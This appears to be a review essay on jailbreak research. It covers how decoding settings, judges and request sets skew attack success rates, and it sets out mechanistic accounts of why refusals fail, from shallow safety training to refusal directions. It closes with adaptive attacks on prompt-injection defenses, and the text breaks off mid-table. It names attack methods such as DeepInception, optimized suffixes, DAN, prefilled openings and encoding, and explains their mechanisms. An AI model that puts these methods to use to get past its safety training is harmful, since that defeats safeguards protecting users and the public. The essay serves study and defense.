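This explains a puzzling result about decoding, the step in which a model picks each next word from a list of probabilities. Earlier researchers had reported that some decoding settings made Llama 2 much easier to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 49 settings on 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 answers per request at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 percent, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave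 others a small chance where they had almost none, and a small chance per answer becomes a large chance of at least one success in 49 answers.

Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna, an open model, DeepInception succeeded on 32 percent of requests with one answer per request, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64 percent with up to 25 answers. When both were allowed at most five answers, DeepInception succeeded on 66 percent and the rewriting attack on 16 percent. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

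The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers in three ways. A keyword search counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. A classifier trained on human preferences scored how risky each answer was. Qwen3, a language model, scored whether each answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

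| Attack, averaged over three models | Keyword search | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The keyword search and the classifier rated translation the best of the eight attacks, while Qwen3 rated it the worst. The classifier scored translation far higher than Qwen3 did but DeepInception far lower, so the two judges differ in more than strictness. Their disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues had not checked Qwen3 against human ratings. However, they read the 50 final answers that Vicuna gave to the translation attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

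A judge's errors can also vary with the model being judged. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior specific to Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful answer.

The choice of requests is another source of error. In one published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, between 31 and 52 percent succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. The study that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80 percent in this category and interpreted them as a failure of OpenAI's models to enforce that policy.

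Many sets of requests are also small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42 to 58 percent. With 25 successes out of 50, it would run from about 36 to 64 percent. Many reported improvements are smaller than these ranges. The reversal Nguyen and colleagues found is too large for this kind of chance variation to explain, though they did not repeat the full experiment.

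Beyer and colleagues also show that two careful teams can get different results from the same attack. They ran GCG on a small Llama model with several reasonable versions of the software. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent depending on details such as the template that marks where each message begins and how precisely the computer stores the model's weights. It fell to 47 percent when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

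### Empty jailbreaks

Some of the successes counted in jailbreak papers are empty jailbreaks, in which the model doesn't refuse but its answer would be of no use to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to repeat a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43 percent of the time on GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent.

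To test how well automated judges handle such answers, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Few of the jailbreaks worked on any of the three models they had planned to use, so they added a fourth whose developer had removed its safety training. On average, keyword search scored the responses 0.48 points too high, and four methods that asked a language model to judge the responses scored them 0.15 to 0.35 points too high. These errors depend on the mix of answers, because a judge that mistakes failures for successes does worst when most attempts fail.

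Keyword search also ranked the 17 jailbreaks badly. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one, so the jailbreaks it rated highest tended to be among the less useful ones, and choosing an attack at random would often have worked better.

The judge that Souly and colleagues built scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other answer on how specific and how convincing it is, converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and averages them, so a rambling answer that never refuses can still score zero. The judge's scores were only 0.01 points higher than human scores on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen3 follow the same scoring instructions and again found that translation mostly produced answers with little useful content.

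Empty answers are common partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to separate a model's ability to answer from its willingness. In both, altering prompts the way jailbreaks do significantly reduced that ability. Getting past the refusal is therefore not enough for an attacker who wants help breaking into a website, because the model must still be able to write good code.

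Persuasion still worked on about half of the requests under Qwen3's stricter scoring, so the results don't show that most jailbreaks are harmless. Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none of the three judges counted a success. When it answered each request 100 times, the keyword search found at least one success for every request, and Qwen3 found one for half of them. An informal reading by hand found one for about 42 percent. Repeating the requests at an ordinary decoding setting was enough to get real help from a model that had at first seemed to refuse everything.

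### Scoring attacks by their value to defenders

A success rate measures an attack's value to an attacker. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, published in July, propose to score an attack by how much it helps a defender who uses it to make a model safer. Their score, AttackSHAP, comes from a method in game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Let v(S) be the safety of a model after the defender has used the set of attacks S, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack's score is the average of

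v(S with the attack added) − v(S)

over every order in which the defender could add the attacks.

Suppose a model's safety starts at 0.2, and attacks A and B expose the same weakness. Using either one or both raises safety to 0.6. Each attack adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score, which averages the two, is 0.2. Suppose instead that attacks C and D expose different weaknesses. Either one alone raises safety only to 0.3, but together they raise it to 0.7. Each adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so it scores 0.25, more than A or B, although it adds much less by itself.

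Even if two jailbreaks look different, they are variants of the same attack for a defender's purposes if defending against one leaves nothing to gain from the other.

Zhou and colleagues tested ten categories of attack on a small Llama 3 model. They ranked the categories by success rate on the undefended model, and again by how much safer the model became when its prompt included defensive examples built from that category alone. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.215. Optimized suffixes had the highest success rate, 62 percent, but their examples ranked seventh for improving safety. Role-play never succeeded and ranked ninth as an attack, but its examples improved safety the second most.

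The result is suggestive, but a correlation based on ten categories is very uncertain, and the rankings exaggerate small differences, since the most useful category scored 0.904 and the seventh 0.846. Another weakness is that the defense used examples in the prompt and didn't change the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues did use safety training on another model, but to test whether they could predict the value of untried combinations of attacks. After measuring 150 combinations, they predicted it well, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual safety.

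The evidence about redundancy is less direct. Zhou and colleagues built overlaps between attacks into 90 artificial test problems, so results on those problems can show that their method handles redundancy, but not that real jailbreaks are redundant. On a real model, Ministral 3, they scored defenses mainly by how many attacks they stopped, with a smaller penalty for refusing harmless requests. The score was 0.196 with no defense, 0.538 with the two individually most useful categories combined, and 0.854 with the best pair they found.

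Attacks that are useful individually therefore need not be useful together. Redundancy may not be the reason, because a redundant attack would add nothing, and some additions seem to have made the results worse. Randomly chosen pairs of categories averaged 0.618 and randomly chosen sets of four averaged 0.534, though each average covers only five sets. The additional examples may have confused the model or made it refuse harmless requests. To find out how many of the catalogued jailbreaks are really the same, researchers would have to defend a model against one attack at a time and measure how well each of the others still works.

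## Why jailbreaks work: training and internal representations

Jailbreaks that look different may exploit the same weakness, and the surest way to tell would be to know why each one works. Some researchers study how training can produce a model that refuses a request in one form but answers it in another. Others study activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes a prompt, and look for what differs between a refusal and an answer.

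Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same jailbreak, because training creates whatever mechanism is found in the model's activations. Explanations based on activations are much easier to test, because anyone with an open model can change its activations. Testing a supposed cause in training means changing it and retraining the model, which outsiders can't do with the models behind commercial chatbots.

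### Two gaps in safety training

A chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process. The first, competing objectives, is that the model's training to refuse can conflict with its training to predict text and follow instructions. An attacker exploits this by writing a prompt so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The second, mismatched generalization, is that safety training uses far less varied data than the training behind the model's general abilities, so the model may understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

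Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design most of a set of 30 attacks, which they tried on 32 harmful requests. The most effective attack combined several simple ones. It got answers to 94 percent of the requests from GPT-4 and 81 percent from Anthropic's Claude v1.3, both models from early 2023. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, it succeeded 93 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 87 percent with Claude. The two ideas therefore led to failures that nobody had seen before. The researchers counted any answer on the right topic as a success, whatever its quality, so some of these successes may be empty jailbreaks.

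An attack can also succeed for a reason its designers did not intend. To check for this, Wei and colleagues changed the part of each attack that was supposed to make it work.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an agreeable opening to the reply | 22% | 0% |
| Asks for a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| Rules out the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
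| Reverses those rules | 0% | 0% |
| Encodes both the request and the reply | 34% | 38% |
| Encodes only the request | 9% | 0% |
| Encodes only the reply | 6% | 3% |

With 32 requests, the gap between 22 and 6 percent is seven successes against two, which could be chance. The second comparison, eight successes against none, is harder to attribute to chance. The encoding results suggest that the two weaknesses work together. If an unfamiliar form were enough alone, encoding only the request should have worked about as well as encoding everything. Wei and colleagues think the opening words of a plain-text reply still lead the model toward a refusal.

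Mismatched generalization also predicts when an attack will fail, since a model can't answer a request it doesn't understand. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave unclear replies to encoded requests, and encoding a request worked no more often than asking plainly. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it was more capable. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, because safety training has to cover each new ability.

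A comparison between developers was the closest the study came to changing the supposed cause. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. The role-play prompt that worked best on GPT-4, with a success rate of 75 percent, never worked on Claude, which even refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked on Claude. Training against one form of request seems to have blocked that form but not others.

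Both ideas do poorly on the last of the four tests, predicting when the failure will not occur. Developers rarely publish their safety training data, so outsiders can't say in advance which requests it covers. Fang and colleagues found that requests packaged as code often worked on GPT-5.1 and hardly ever on GPT-OSS-120B, but mismatched generalization could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Competing objectives has a similar problem. Without a measure of how strongly each objective influences the model, any successful jailbreak can be explained by saying that helpfulness outweighed safety. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is only indirect.

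Later work has tried to make these ideas more precise. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons for the failures "insufficiently understood" and sorts them by the kinds of language that each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model can resist several techniques individually and still fail when an attacker combines them.

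Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the competition inside the model. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, during an attack that leads a model to continue a text rather than respond to it. They called heads safety heads if switching them off made the attack succeed more often, and continuation heads if switching them off made it succeed less often. In Llama 2, making three safety heads five times as strong cut the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 58 to 16 percent. Strengthening three continuation heads by the same amount instead raised it to 92 percent.

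This is causal evidence for two opposing influences, whose existence Wei and colleagues could only infer. But the test is partly circular, because Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by their effect on the same attack. They also examined only two models and one type of jailbreak, so the heads may not play the same roles in other models or under other jailbreaks.

### Training that reaches only the first few words

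Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a more specific account of what safety training does. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a model writes its reply one token at a time. The probability of a particular harmful reply is therefore a product:

P(reply) = P(first token) × P(rest of the reply, given the first token).

Suppose the first factor is 0.7 and the second is 0.9 before safety training. If training lowers the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the harmful reply becomes very rare. But an attacker who gets the model past the first token still has a 90 percent chance of getting the rest.

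To see whether real training works like this, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with the original models. They gave each pair 330 harmful requests together with harmful answers that another model had already written. At every position in an answer, they measured how far training had changed the probabilities of the next token:

D = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q),

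where p is a token's probability in the trained model and q its probability in the original. D is zero wherever training has changed nothing. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

The original models also needed very little help to refuse harmful requests. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. People who begin by refusing usually go on refusing, and the model had learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings likely.

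Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. People who write example replies for training don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own replies, so once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

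This account covers four attacks that had seemed separate:

- **Supplied openings.** In some systems an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer in place, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully 42.1 percent of the time.
- **Optimized suffixes.** The search usually looks for text that makes an agreeable opening likely and ignores the rest of the reply.
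- **Repeated sampling.** Among many random replies, a few will happen not to start with a refusal.
- **Further training.** Six small updates on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and they changed the first few tokens most.

The researchers then changed the supposed cause by training Llama 2 further on 256 safety examples, many of which start with a harmful answer and abruptly switch to a refusal. This raised D at later positions, as intended.

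| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first two rows are weak evidence, because the new examples closely resemble that attack. The other rows are better evidence, because the training included neither suffixes nor unusual sampling. Some of the improvement may have come simply from more safety training, since about half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals. Suffixes still worked nearly a fifth of the time, so shallow training can't be the only reason they succeed.

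In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues again trained the model on harmful examples, but penalized changes to its probabilities much more strongly for the first five tokens than for later ones. After this training, 4.6 percent of answers were harmful, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty. Together, the two experiments are the best causal evidence for any explanation based on training, because they changed the training itself.

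How far safety training reaches into a reply depends on the training method, so shallowness is not a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that presents the training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed the unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did.

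This account explains why a model keeps helping once it has started, but not why a role-play prompt or an encoded request gets it to start. Explaining that requires examining what happens while the model processes the prompt.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a simple difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. At each layer and token, a model's activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

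r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests.

The result is an arrow from the typical harmless point to the typical harmful one. They computed an arrow for every layer and each token between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They kept the arrow that worked best when tested on other requests, meaning that removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and neither changed much else.

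If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the difference r would be (4, 0). Removing this direction from an activation of (4.5, 3) leaves (0, 3). Adding r to a harmless activation of (1.2, 3) gives (5.2, 3), whose first number is close to the harmful average of 5.

Arditi and colleagues removed and added this direction in 13 open models from five families, the largest with 72 billion weights. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to discuss the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Scores on most tests of general ability barely changed, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

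This is a very strong result on the test of changing the supposed cause. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because an attacker who can only write prompts can't edit activations. To connect the result to jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues examined one optimized suffix on one small model. The direction was strongly active for harmful requests and stayed so when they appended random text. When they appended the suffix instead, its activation dropped to about the level for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The researchers say that studying one suffix on one model doesn't fully explain the attack.

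Another result suggests that the direction doesn't fully control refusal. With the direction removed and no system message, the largest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 62.9 percent of 159 requests. With its usual system message, it did so for only 4.4 percent. The figures for the largest Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were 79.2 and 78.0 percent. Something other than this direction kept Llama 2 from answering, and the wording of the system message did not seem to fully explain its refusals.

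It was also unclear what the direction represents. The harmful requests were the ones the models refused, so the subtraction could not separate a signal that a request is harmful from a signal that the model will refuse it. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect, without settling what it represents. Researchers still compute it by subtracting averages, but they don't always use the same groups of requests. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests a model refused with requests it did not refuse.

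### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the signals for harmfulness and refusal can be told apart. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *HARC* that the same subtraction gives a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction at the tokens that follow, just before the reply.

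The main evidence comes from adding each direction to a model's internal representations of harmless requests. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, adding the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment. Zhao and colleagues measured that judgment with a reversed question, to which a model should agree if the request is harmful and say no if it is harmless. A tendency to refuse would therefore lead the model to say no, even though a judgment of harm would lead it to agree. According to a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a model may also refuse a request that it judges harmless.

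If a model's signals for harm and refusal are separate, a jailbreak could suppress refusal and leave the recognition of harm intact. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied this, mostly on small models, by supplying the opening of the model's reply. Kwon trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, to detect harm at the last token of the prompt. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, a supplied opening cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100 to 3 percent. The probe's harm score for the requests the model now answered averaged 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1.

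Kwon points out that part of this result was inevitable, because a language model processes text from left to right and words at the start of the reply can't alter activations at earlier positions. But Kwon did establish that the model had registered the harm strongly and complied anyway. Adding the harm signal back during the first half of a short reply restored refusals for 42 percent of requests. Adding it during the second half restored refusals for only 6 percent, even at double strength. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' conclusion that the outcome depends on the start of the reply, though the critical stretch was longer than a token or two.

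Kwon also repeated part of the experiment on a model without safety training. Blocking its attention to the supplied opening cut harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere had no effect. Since this model had no safety training to disable, the opening must work largely through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. Wei and colleagues had proposed this tendency in 2023 as one side of the conflict they called "competing objectives."

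*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies, and found that activations at these markers separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the reply had gone. Activations at the reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. The model's activations therefore contain information about harm, but this information seems to have little influence on what the model writes next.

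### More than one direction

Researchers have also challenged the word "single" in Arditi and colleagues' title. Arditi and colleagues had shown that removing one direction is enough to stop many refusals, but they had not ruled out that other directions would work too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They adjusted a direction step by step, rather than subtracting averages, until adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them, with as little effect as possible on harmless requests.

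They found whole regions of such directions, in the shape of cones. A cone consists of every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the arrows b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. With two arrows, for example, the cone is the quarter-plane between them, and any arrow inside it should affect refusal. In every model they tested, the researchers found working cones with up to five dimensions, although in the Qwen models they examined by size, more of the directions sampled from a cone failed as its dimension increased.

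A cone could still belong to a single mechanism that responds to many related directions. Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, because each layer computes its output from everything it receives. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged in every layer.

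Several directions came close to meeting the criterion and still affected refusal. In a small Gemma model, removing four of them together stopped refusals more effectively than removing Arditi and colleagues' direction. A prompt can also act on one of these directions, since suffixes optimized to suppress it jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time.

The search trained every direction toward the same example replies, which the researchers had produced with the original refusal direction. They note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A search in a space with thousands of dimensions may also find directions that disrupt refusal when removed but play little part in ordinary refusals. The suffix experiment answers this objection for one direction in one model.

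Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as an incomplete question or a request for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. They compared pairs of directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In a Gemma model the values were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

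Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, in about the same proportion whichever direction they used. The style of refusal varied by direction, from citing a policy to asking for more information.

A shared core would explain both findings. Suppose each direction is the sum of two parts of length 1, one common to all the directions and one unique to that direction, with all these parts at right angles to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.5, but adding either one adds the common part. Joad and colleagues found signs of such a core using sparse autoencoders, the tool that Gorton and Lewis had used on image classifiers. Some internal features were active across many kinds of refusal, and others were specific to a few.

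Removing directions gave a less uniform result. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests but still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in categories unrelated to safety. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found is therefore better described as the main control for safety refusals than as the control for all refusals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, notes that the first demonstration was in English.

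### Do all jailbreaks use the same mechanism?

Even if refusals share a core, jailbreaks might interfere with it in different ways. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested for a common mechanism in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, with 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods. They trained probes to predict, from the activations at the end of a prompt, whether the attempt would succeed. Half of the attempts in their data had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on three of five open models, and at least 70 percent on the other two.

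These figures are for attack methods that the probes had seen in training. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Mean accuracy was typically under 70 percent, and on some attacks the probes did worse than guessing. Probes did consistently better only on a model from the French company Mistral, which the researchers describe as lacking safety training. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts.

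The failure to generalize has another possible explanation. Some attacks succeed far more often than others. On the Qwen model, the median method succeeded 10 percent of the time and the best more than 60 percent. A probe could therefore score well on known attacks by detecting the style of the most successful methods. It would then fail on a new attack, even if all the attacks worked through the same mechanism.

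Kirch and colleagues addressed part of this concern by changing activations along the direction that a probe associated with jailbreak success. With their more flexible probes, these changes could nearly double the rate of harmful answers, or reduce it about as well as extra safety training did. At least some of what these probes had learned to detect was therefore a cause of jailbreaks, not just correlated with them. This does not show that each attack has its own cause.

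In July 2026, Chua and colleagues provided more direct evidence by measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals during three kinds of attack: DAN, a well-known role-play prompt; PAIR, which uses prompts written by a model; and CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code. The table gives their results for successful attacks on a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
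|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The three attacks produced different internal patterns before the model began its response. PAIR is the hardest to reconcile with the original account of refusal, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was active. One possible reason is that Chua and colleagues took these measurements in a late layer, where the two directions are clearly separate, while Arditi and colleagues chose the layer that gave them the most control over refusals. The signal measured in the late layer may not be the one that determines whether the model refuses.

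Measuring signals also doesn't prove that suppressing them caused the jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate the harmfulness and refusal signals together, and the average success rate of four attacks fell by more than three quarters. This supports their diagnosis, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could explain some of the drop. The study covered only one attack of each kind, so it's unclear whether all role-play prompts produce the same pattern as DAN.

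### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that one explanation can cover every jailbreak. They point out that a strategy may work for requests about violence and fail for requests about computer crime. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that the model answers. It then looks for the fewest internal changes that would bring the refusal back:

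1. Match the tokens of the jailbreak with those of the plain request.
2. Estimate, for each token and each feature that a sparse autoencoder has identified, how much closer the model would come to its original refusal if that feature had the value it has in the plain request.
3. Make the single change with the largest estimated effect.
4. Recompute the estimates, since the first change may have altered the value of the others, and repeat until the model refuses.

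Restoring refusals in a Llama model took six changes on average. Two earlier methods usually failed to restore them even after 20 changes. In the early layers, the changes that mattered most were to the words of the request, while in later layers they were almost all to punctuation and the markers before the reply.

LOCA does well on the test of changing the cause, since every explanation it gives is a set of changes that reverses the outcome. It does badly on the other tests because it is designed to explain a single jailbreak. Such an explanation doesn't help predict the next jailbreak, cover other attacks or identify safe conditions. LOCA also copies values from a prompt that the model refused, so a successful set of changes shows one way to restore refusal, but not necessarily how the jailbreak worked.

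The explanations could still add up to a more general one. If researchers ran LOCA on thousands of jailbreaks and the same few features kept appearing, that would be good evidence for a common mechanism. If each type of attack had its own features, Kirch and colleagues' conclusion would have stronger support.

For now, the evidence best fits a middle position. Refusals seem to share a last stage, which would explain why Arditi and colleagues could turn so many of them off with one direction and why Joad and colleagues' 11 directions had such similar effects. Attacks appear to interfere with this stage by hiding the harm, by weakening the link between harm and refusal, or by making the model start its reply the way the attacker wants.

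### A general cause in the structure of the model

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (May 2026), Chen, Liu and Cao argue that a more general cause lies behind these routes. Their theory treats a prompt as a long list of numbers, the form in which a model processes it, and they examine what happens when those numbers change slightly. Only some changes affect how the model interprets the harm in the request.

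Let g be the slope of the model's tendency to answer as the input changes. Split g into two parts:

g = (part that changes the interpretation of harm) + R.

If R is not zero, an attacker can move the input a short distance ε along R. This raises the tendency to answer by about ε times the length of R, while the interpretation of harm stays the same to a first approximation. Suppose the input is two numbers, the interpretation depends only on the first, and g = (4, 3). Then R = (0, 3), and a step of 0.1 along R raises the tendency to answer by 0.3. Chen and colleagues call R a refusal-escape direction.

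It disappears only if the decision to refuse depends solely on the model's interpretation of harm. Chen and colleagues prove that R is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some of these parts have a fixed form, such as the steps that rescale activations between layers. Unless exact mathematical conditions hold, their contributions are nonzero for nearly all inputs in the region the theory covers. The parts that training can shape more freely would have to cancel these contributions while still doing everything the model needs for ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between safety and usefulness, though only under the theory's assumptions.

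This theory is compatible with the evidence for several mechanisms. Role-play and optimized suffixes could each follow a different escape direction, and under the theory both would be cases of the same flaw. The theory also suggests why adding text helps an attacker, since more tokens give the attacker more numbers to change. In the researchers' experiments, added tokens could expose escape directions that the original request had not.

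Among the explanations of jailbreaks, the theory gives the clearest condition for safety, but nobody can yet check whether a deployed model meets it. A nonzero R doesn't guarantee that a jailbreak exists, because an attacker has to choose whole words and there may be none that move the input along R. Even when there are, the effect may be too small to turn a refusal into an answer. The theory also doesn't predict which kind of prompt would work.

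The theory may also be too narrow. By definition, an escape direction leaves the model's interpretation of the harm intact. That matches DAN, which suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal active. But in Chua and colleagues' measurements, PAIR and CodeAttack both suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt. If that signal is a fair measure of how the model interprets a request, the theory in its present form doesn't cover two of the three attacks.

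## How language-model defenses fared against adaptive attacks

Developers can start defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections without a complete explanation of them. They can add warnings to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, or use a second model to screen inputs and outputs. Papers that propose such defenses often report that almost no attacks succeed. Most of these results come from static evaluations, which use attacks written before the defense existed.

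### What a static score measures

A low attack success rate in a static evaluation may have little to do with the defense. AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, has an AI agent do everyday tasks while some of the material it reads contains hidden instructions. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the test's standard attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A defense that did nothing would have earned a perfect score on that model. An automated search for better attacks succeeded in 75 percent of the scenarios.

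A defense may also recognize only one way of wording an attack. Ma, Li and colleagues (*AutoDojo*, 2026) used PIGuard, a small classifier, to delete suspicious sentences before an agent read them. PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. After another language model had six rounds to rewrite the hidden instructions, 28 percent of the attacks succeeded.

Static tests also tend to give the attacker only one try. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared a fixed set of jailbreaks with an attacking language model that could make up to ten attempts per request. The strongest defense marked off the user's message, reminded the target model of its safety rules and then had it review its own answer. On a small Qwen model, the attack success rate against this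 defense rose from 9.7 percent in the static test to 45.0 percent with up to ten attempts. Without a defense, it rose from 34.0 to 74.3 percent.

Most of the increase remained when the attacking model could not see the replies and was told only that each attempt had failed. Much of an adaptive attacker's success may therefore come from repeated attempts rather than from learning how the defense works. This distinction matters little for choosing a defense, since real attackers can also try again, but it matters for learning from the attack why the defense failed.

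### Twelve defenses, four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes adaptive attacks on twelve defenses. Three of the defenses add text to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, and four are filters. The other two rely on information the attacker is not supposed to have. One of these, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails.

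The team used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, the standard method against image defenses, but the team found this unreliable for text and used it on only one of the twelve defenses. The second was a language model that learned to write attacks by reinforcement learning. The third was a search in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

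The table gives the search attack's results on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

| Defense | Standard attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
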